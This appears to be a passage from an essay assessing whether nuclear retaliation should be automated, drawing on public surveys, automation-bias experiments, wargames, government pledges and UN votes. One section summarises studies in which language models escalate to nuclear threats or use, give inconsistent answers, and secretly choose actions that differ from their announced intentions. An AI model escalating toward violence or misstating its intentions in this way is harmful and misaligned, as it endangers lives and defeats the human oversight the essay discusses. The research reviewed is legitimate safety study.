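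In the scenario, Russia uses its threat to protect an invasion. The computer fires because NATO has used conventional weapons against troops in Estonia, even though nobody has attacked Russia with nuclear weapons. The results therefore don't show whether automated retaliation would deter a nuclear first strike, which is what Lowther and McGiffin want it to do. The scenario doesn't involve warning time either. The results suggest that an aggressor with plenty of time might have a different motive for automating.

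In the scenario, respondents also read that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia's system existed, so Russia did not have to prove it. Schwartz and Horowitz left the effect of doubts about the system's existence to future research, and that effect could well be larger than the ones they measured.

The MPs also answered the survey alone, whereas in a real crisis the prime minister would consult ministers, generals and allies, and NATO might look for a way to disable the system. Even a successful threat could have bad effects for Russia. In the first study, explicit threats increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, although automating the threat made no significant difference to either.

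More importantly, people can believe a threat, and some of them can back down because of it, and nuclear war can still become more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO would cross the line 50 percent of the time if Putin controlled the weapons and 41 percent of the time if a computer did. Suppose also that Putin would carry out his threat one time in ten and the computer nine times in ten. The chance of nuclear use is then

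0.50 × 0.1 = 5% with Putin in control, and

0.41 × 0.9 ≈ 37% with the computer in control.

The computer would prevent a few clashes between NATO and Russia but make most of the others nuclear. To keep the risk at 5 percent, it could fire no more than about 12 percent of the time, so its response would hardly be automatic. The MPs' estimates imply a better result because they thought the computer only slightly more likely to fire than Putin. But a program that fires whenever it detects NATO missiles ought to be much more likely to fire than Putin, who can change his mind.

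### How people treat a machine's advice

Even if a government rejects automated launch, its leader might approve whatever the software recommends. This would be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, three people died in two accidents with American Patriot missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated system and to the crews' practice of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but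 the crew rejected that identification.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

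People's background in AI affected how often they changed their answer after AI advice. Those who knew least about AI and had used it least did so about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every round right.

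These figures measure how much the AI influenced people, which isn't the same as bias, because some of its advice was correct. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart may be wise to take advice from a well-tested program.

The experiment is less useful on time pressure, the factor that matters most to the argument about short warning. Horowitz and Kahn thought earlier research had already established its effects well, and didn't set out to test them. The harder rounds seem to have combined a shorter time limit with a worse view of the aircraft, and they always came last, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of haste. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an AI and about 4 points more often after advice from a human. Difficulty apparently made people rely more on advice from either source.

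### Soldiers are more skeptical

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They counted how often people switched to a wrong answer because an AI recommended it, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public did so in 9.0 percent of these rounds with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent.

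Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so they make people look more careful than they were. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, about 18 percent of the public and 8 percent of the cadets followed it, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably an overestimate. They analyzed about as many rounds as one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer. If so, the figure includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust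 of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, which may have helped, but they were also volunteers and much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. The adjustment for skill should correct for some of this. The cadets also answered three years after the public, who were surveyed in 2022, and by then the cadets had probably all seen a chatbot make things up.

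*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, found the opposite of automation bias in an experiment on serving Israeli military personnel. Participants had to approve or reject air strikes, as Shereshevsky describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The 2,015 participants used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the summary in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI, especially when many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

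Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One is that it compares trust in machines with trust in people, and an officer could trust an AI less than a colleague and still trust it too much. A commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching, and pointed to reports that Israeli officers in Gaza had approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the pace reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the commanders' rules mattered more than any individual officer's bias.

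Senior officers seem only moderately wary of full autonomy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of military AI used in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Features such as accuracy and human control varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59, still slightly above neutral, for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell much further, to 0.47, when the AI caused the most civilian deaths.

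Lushenko notes that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It also recorded what officers said about trust, which might differ from how they would act. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre watched what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. They found that people working with an AI tool didn't necessarily give any weight to its data.

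### A leader with minutes to approve a launch

None of these participants was deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and seven seconds with a picture of an aircraft is very different from a president's ten minutes on the phone with a general. Still, the experiments suggest that a president wouldn't automatically obey a machine, and that the danger depends a good deal on how the advice is delivered.

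The Israeli results are the most reassuring, because the participants grew more suspicious of the AI as the possible harm increased, and no decision could do more harm than a nuclear launch. But an officer who rejects an air strike can usually order it later, while a president who rejects a recommendation to launch may hear that the silo missiles will be destroyed in a few minutes. When both choices look terrible, it's harder to predict whether caution will lead a president to launch or to wait.

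Distrust of machines also helps only if the president knows that a machine is involved. Shanahan worried that leaders might not be able to tell which parts of a briefing came from software. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 24 percent of the time on the advice of a well-tested human analyst, regardless of their own skill at the task. If a general presents a program's conclusion as the command's own assessment, the president might trust it as if it came from a human analyst. A simple precaution would be to label the judgements that come from software.

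The cadets could also compare the AI's advice with the picture in front of them. A president can't do this with infrared readings, and is in some ways more like the people who failed every practice round. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had direct access to the sensors and knew how they usually behaved. The experiments support keeping such people in the process, with enough time to check the warning, and suggest that a president's approval alone would be a weaker safeguard.

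Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If a warning program correctly dismissed thousands of harmless rocket launches, officers would have good reason to trust it and might be checking it least carefully when it failed. They might also miss a real attack because the program gave no warning. The aircraft experiments didn't test that kind of error, since respondents couldn't revise an answer unless they had received advice.

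Requiring human approval might still make an accidental nuclear war much less likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, and the software wrongly recommends a launch in one in ten of those alarms. A fully automated system would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a century. If a president had to approve each launch and followed bad advice as often as the cadets did, 8 percent of the time, it would happen about once in 1,250 years. At the public's rate of 18 percent, it would happen about once in 550 years.

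These rates come from people looking at pictures of planes, so the true rates could be much higher or lower. The president's mistakes would also be linked to the software's, since an alarm realistic enough to fool the software is more likely to fool the president. Even so, a president who was somewhat too trusting would prevent most of the mistaken launches that an automated system would carry out.

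How officials describe the software to the president could matter too. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when Kahn and colleagues told them that an adviser, human or AI, was extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when told it was still being tested. For software meant to recognize a nuclear attack, "still being tested" would be the more honest description, since nobody can test it on a real attack.

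## Wargames and tests of language models in nuclear crises

The surveys and aircraft tests recorded what people chose when deciding alone. In a wargame, people take roles in an invented crisis and argue about what to do, which is closer to how a government decides. Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play wargames. The games with human players bear mainly on the fifth step of the argument for automation, that leaders would accept the loss of control, while the tests of models bear more on the third, that a machine would restore the ability to retaliate.

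### What teams did about a command system they couldn't trust

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and sent in forces. In the second, the neighbor invaded the rest of the country and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

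Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team a way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command system, a similar vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. The hack would probably work, and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They made the hack this powerful to see whether even the worst case would change decisions. They think such a hack is unlikely against a real command system with backups.

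| Could hack the neighbor | Had a flaw in its own system | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 11% |
| No | Yes | None |
| No | No | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 percent is roughly six teams and 11 percent roughly three, so that difference could be chance. The difference between teams with the hack and teams without it is harder to attribute to chance.

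The teams that had only the flaw didn't fire early, contrary to a common theory about states that fear losing control of their weapons. Many of their players said the flaw made them more cautious, and some doubted that their weapons would work. The hack was more dangerous because it made teams confident that they could disarm the neighbor, and many teams combined it with plans for air strikes or raids on nuclear forces.

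But the flaw did lead some teams to authorize lower-ranking commanders to launch (predelegation) or to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams chose one or the other, but they give no count. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would announce that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own after a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war".

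These plans are the most direct evidence for the fifth step, because people who faced the problem chose the remedy that some strategists predict. But they chose it because they feared hacking, not because warning time was short. They also had little to lose in a game that lasted about three hours and in which no opponent responded to their plans. Only 16 percent of the players called themselves nuclear experts. The team that would announce automatic retaliation put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff, as the commitment argument would predict.

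One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the hack used it, as did 92 percent of those with both the hack and the flaw. Just over 30 percent of the teams without a hack wrote one into their plans. If a team planning a hack had played against the one with the retaliation order, the hack could easily have started a nuclear war, though it was meant to prevent one.

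### Turning up the autonomy

In 2020 RAND reported on a wargame about a conventional crisis in which some weapons could act on their own. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Raising autonomy resembles throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, except that a player can reverse it. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The players weren't deciding about nuclear weapons, so they may have accepted more risk than a real cabinet would.

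CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games held in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. Only some knew how advanced their rival's military AI was. The two groups' estimates of nuclear risk didn't differ significantly, even after the rival had hit their warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons. But the players who didn't know how advanced the AI was chose stronger conventional strikes in reply. CSIS warns that strikes on a rival's networks could blind it and set off a dead hand.

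CSIS found no significant difference among 29 people, which is too little evidence for its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it. CSIS also thinks no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. The game didn't test this, and some of Schneider and colleagues' teams were willing to do something close to it for nuclear retaliation.

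Neither CSIS nor Schneider and colleagues varied how long players had to decide, so their games can't show whether a cabinet with six minutes would be more tempted to automate than one with an hour. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, has called for more experimental wargames to study how AI affects people making hard decisions.

### The same question five times

Early tests of language models in simulated crises gave worrying results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models act for countries in conflict and found that they escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to the team's brief for Stanford HAI, a research institute. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

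Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight more recent models on 151 scenarios written by experts. About half the scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about the danger to the state. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

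The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made one. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different forces and doctrines. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 8 or 23 percent is high.

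The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model's answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. For 11 percent, they included both a nuclear option and not escalating at all.

| Model | All five answers matched | Answers included nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
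| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Consistency didn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

Some of the inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves considerable randomness. A designer could lower it to get more repeatable answers. But if a model was about equally likely to choose either of two options, a small change in the question might still alter its answer.

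### Deadlines that ended the game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 whole crises in pairs, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

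Payne counted tactical nuclear use by at least one side in 95 percent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it seems to include every option he ranked at or above limited nuclear use, and two of those are only threats. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of those games ended well before the deadline because one side won outright. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The average severity of the other two models' actions hardly differed between the two kinds of game.

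Payne's deadlines set a last turn, after which the side with more territory won, so a model that was behind near the end had little to gain from restraint. Unlike a short missile warning, the deadlines didn't give the models less time to think. The results are therefore weak evidence that time pressure makes machines dangerous.

The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and rising powers. In one game with a deadline, the model read that its opponent might be about to launch a nuclear attack and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the model's government would be destroyed if it lost. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He says GPT-5.2 also held back in the first-strike story when nothing enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline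 mattered. However, none of the nine open-ended games he lists used that story.

The rules favored escalation too, because a side generally gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its opponent. Payne also programmed in accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident replaced a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

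In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that a game's rules and goals explain more of the escalation than the models do. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference mattered.

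Small changes in wording that a designer might easily think harmless can also affect whether a model launches. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, and told them that launching would win at once and that the opponent couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent.

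GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a state in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Leading a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leading a state for up to 12–20 turns | 100% of games |
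| Touchent, in English | Last move against an opponent that can't retaliate | 100% of runs |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and Payne's count may include threats. Even so, this table doesn't show how cautious GPT-5.2 is in general. A government would have to test the exact system it meant to use, with the same goals, options and wording.

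### A decision that happens once

None of these studies tested automated launch. The researchers told the models what was happening, whereas an automated retaliation system would have to work out from sensor data whether an attack was real. Most of the models' choices were also about whether to escalate, not whether to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on their own country's territory. Newer models have replaced many of those tested and may behave differently.

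A retaliation system doesn't have to be a language model. Perimeter relied on sensors and radio links, and the system Lowther and McGiffin propose could use fixed rules to choose among responses the president had approved. Fixed rules give the same answer whenever the data are the same, so the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found wouldn't affect them. But they do badly in situations their designers didn't foresee, which is the main reason to want a more flexible system. A language model would be more flexible, but a government that used one would have to deal with its inconsistency.

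That inconsistency threatens both halves of the "always/never" rule, and so both deterrence and safety. A machine that gives different answers to the same question could fail to retaliate against a real attack or fire when it shouldn't. This weakens the third step of the argument, at least for a system that leaves the decision to a language model like the ones tested.

Engineers could run the model several times and take the majority answer. If the model wrongly recommended a launch in 20 percent of independent runs on a false alarm, the majority of five runs would be wrong about 6 percent of the time. But if it were wrong in 60 percent of runs, the majority would be wrong about 68 percent of the time. Voting reduces random errors but makes an error more likely when the model is wrong in most runs. League and Dawson compare voting on such systematic errors to weighing a steak repeatedly while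 the butcher's thumb is on the scale.

A system that keeps reassessing a crisis has another problem, because it can decide to wait many times but can launch only once. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it wrongly decides to launch at each assessment, and that the assessments are independent. After 100 assessments, the chance that it has launched is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real assessments wouldn't be independent, since the system would receive much the same data each time. Designers could also require several launch decisions in a row, which would make random launches rarer but could delay retaliation against a real attack. A president using the same model as an adviser could ask it again and, if its answers differed, take that as a reason to wait.

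## What governments have pledged, said and bought

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine, all except Israel and North Korea. SIPRI counts just over half, probably because some of the seven statements are vague. These promises are the most direct evidence against the fifth step of the argument for automation, that leaders would accept the loss of control. But they differ in what they forbid, and no government is known to have kept one during a warning of incoming missiles.

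### What the promises forbid

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, in which software launches a response that the president approved in advance, makes a good test of the wording.

The United States, Britain and France made the widest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes their commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and ..." decisions to use nuclear weapons. This rules out software that launches weapons by itself and, because it includes "informing" decisions, also covers warning and advice. But the three governments didn't say how much a person has to do, so an officer who reads a program's conclusion aloud to the president would arguably count as involved.

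In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Six months earlier Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The statement China agreed to was narrower and doesn't mention warning, advice or carrying out an order. A government that built Lowther and McGiffin's system could claim to comply because a president would have made the decision in advance. That would be a stretch, since nobody would control the launch once the sensors reported an attack, but the text doesn't settle the question.

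It also leaves open whether a veto counts as control. The Pentagon distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must authorize a weapon before it engages a target, from a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop it. A machine that launched after five minutes unless the president cancelled would have a human on the loop.

Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 says AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". Lowther and McGiffin's system would violate that principle. The quoted passage states a policy without banning anything outright, and it doesn't cover software that affects what the president is told.

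The Trump administration has kept the commitment. Its report for the 2026 NPT review conference said the United States would "in all cases" retain a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Biden administration's 2022 policy review had promised this for "all actions critical to" those tasks. The difference in wording probably means little, although a strict reading of the newer, shorter sentence might let software handle some critical steps alone, provided a person took part somewhere. The administration's decision to repeat the promise matters more, because it is hostile to international rules on AI.

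| Statement | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions | How much the person must do |
| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" at all times, whatever use it makes of AI | What counts as control |
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over the decision | Warning, advice, decisions made in advance |
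| US law, fiscal year 2025 | Human actions in carrying out the president's decisions | Warning and advice |
| China, 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control | Which weapons are relevant, and when a human must act |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders | Who decides if those leaders are dead |
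| India, 2026 | Decisions remain under human control | Warning, advice, decisions made in advance |

The promises in the table leave two gaps. First, all of them would permit predelegation, because a general is human, although Britain's word "political" is hard to reconcile with that. (One reported option in Britain's letters of last resort leaves the choice to a submarine captain.) Second, a promise about artificial intelligence may not cover simpler machines such as Perimeter, which contained no AI by the definition in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. That commentary, from a Singapore research school, defines AI in this setting as systems trained on data, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules.

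### Russia, South Asia and two states without a promise

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that human control was "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. It also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them clearly. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) likewise finds that states have no shared understanding of these terms, but treats this as a reason to work on definitions.

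Russia's 2026 statement is more specific about nuclear weapons. It would fit Perimeter as Yarynich described it, with officers in a bunker making the final judgment, but it is less clear how leaders could provide the strict oversight if they had just died.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made India's pledge at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. Pakistan has expressed its support indirectly. It noted that some states had committed to meaningful human control over nuclear decisions, called this "a principle Pakistan supports", and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Pakistan also endorsed a text agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul that repeats the Western wording of 2022 almost exactly. Sixty countries signed the text, but the United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to do so, according to the Future of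 Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would decide to use them.

Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The same law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over the weapons. "Automatically" may therefore mean that officers have standing orders to fire, which would be predelegation and would need no computer. The law could also be partly bluff, since a state can benefit from such a threat without building anything. Even so, it is the nearest thing to an official commitment to automatic retaliation, and Horowitz named North Korea first among the countries likely to be tempted by automation.

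### The vote in New York

In autumn 2025 Mexico put forward the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, with or without AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The non-binding resolution passed on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

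No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations lists nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France voted against Mexico's text, although it contains a principle they had announced themselves and quotes promises by all three. They explained their votes on nuclear resolutions jointly, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). According to RSIS, they objected that the text didn't reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Some governments without nuclear weapons partly agreed. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland, which voted in favor, says the text could have made more of how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan said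 it abstained because risks and opportunities need to be balanced.

Russia called the debate premature until the nuclear powers had discussed the subject among themselves, but they do not appear to be doing so. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that an official five-power dialogue on nuclear risk left out AI, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting human control into practice. Pakistan objected instead that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how states manage those systems.

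The opponents objected to more than the wording. Reaching Critical Will, which tracks disarmament votes, records that seven states in the committee opposed even the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of its original text to win over the nuclear powers, which withheld their support anyway. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting it in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its objection to "centralized control over a critical technology".

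The votes are poor evidence that anyone plans to automate retaliation. They show that nuclear powers don't want other countries supervising their command systems. India, for example, abstained in December and made its own promise two months later. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds in both documents the conviction that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions.

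The United States, Russia and France mentioned human control in their reports for the 2026 NPT review conference. In June 2026, governments and campaigners met in Geneva to discuss military AI, mostly its use in conventional war. Arms Control Today (2026) reported that many participants insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear use.

### What officials say about time

American commanders want AI to speed up the work that precedes a decision. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, as saying in October 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Cotton's successor said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data. Neither commander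 proposed in these statements that a machine should make the decision.

Many diplomats worry instead that AI will leave less time to decide. The UN resolution warns that AI could shorten "action and response windows", and participants in Geneva feared that faster combat would leave less time for informed judgment. Both sides could be right, because AI could affect the time before a missile warning differently from the time after it. Software that classifies a launch faster gives the president a little longer to think. But if both armies use AI to fight a conventional war faster, their leaders will have had less time to understand the war before any missile warning comes.

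Cotton also saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Such integration may make military sense, but it could worsen the entanglement Acton warns about.

Serving officials rarely advocate automatic retaliation in public, and Russian ones have done so mainly to boast or threaten. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be during an online exchange of insults. Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The quarrel was minor, but Medvedev's hint drew a counter-threat and no visible concession, whereas in the game of chicken such a threat is supposed to make the other side back down.

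### What the Pentagon is buying

Public spending on nuclear AI goes mostly to the early part of the process, where Mineiro wanted it. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes a program that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

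A program like Northrop Grumman's might have helped in October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. It would have helped less in June 1980, when the faulty chip generated warnings of missiles that no sensor had detected. To catch that kind of error, Agahi suggests using AI to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. This seems a good use of AI, because a false report of a fault would lead officers to check the equipment without putting any missiles on alert.

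Combining the data could undermine dual phenomenology. If one program merges the satellite and radar readings and the president sees only the result, a fault in the program could look like confirmation from both, much as happened in November 1979. The new software would be safer if officers could still see each sensor's data separately.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command systems from hackers, but the department gives higher priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This seems to conflict with the claim that AI is integral to Strategic Command's mission, but both can be true if the command mostly uses AI to sort data, as its commander's description suggests. Commanders also have a reason to make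 their use of AI sound impressive, because the Pentagon has told them to build an "AI-first" workforce.

The largest sums in the nuclear command budget also suggest that the government intends to keep the president in the decision. They pay for new flying command centers and hardened communications satellites that keep a president in touch with the forces, and a government that meant to do without the president would need fewer of them. This spending isn't proof, since an automated system would also need communications that survive an attack.

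The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, by Daniel Boguslaw, draws on contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the attention to launch decisions overlooks the AI the US military is building into "left of launch" operations. These aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes. Such an operation need not involve an American nuclear weapon, so a promise about nuclear use wouldn't cover it. If Boguslaw is right, a government that thinks AI can find its hidden launchers has a new reason to fear losing them. That fear supports the second step of the argument for automation, however long missiles would take to arrive.

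### The case that leaders won't give up control

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the fullest argument against the fifth step. It holds that militaries buy AI to save money, time or staff, or to do things they are bad at, such as finding thousands of moving targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago, so militaries have little need for AI to direct these weapons.

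The article argues on political grounds that no leader would let AI make the most important decision of his life. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public in which only 3 percent think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Autocrats are even less willing to share power, and in China the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. On this view, Biden and Xi could agree so easily because neither would ever have considered doing what they promised not to do.

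This argument is persuasive for leaders who expect to be alive, but much weaker for a dead hand, because a leader who sets one up keeps the decision for as long as he can make it. The Soviet leadership was also reluctant to share power, yet it built Perimeter. Fear of decapitation has probably grown since the promises of 2022 and 2024, because American and Israeli strikes in 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its commanders. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the strikes have presumably made Kim Jong Un more worried about a similar attack.

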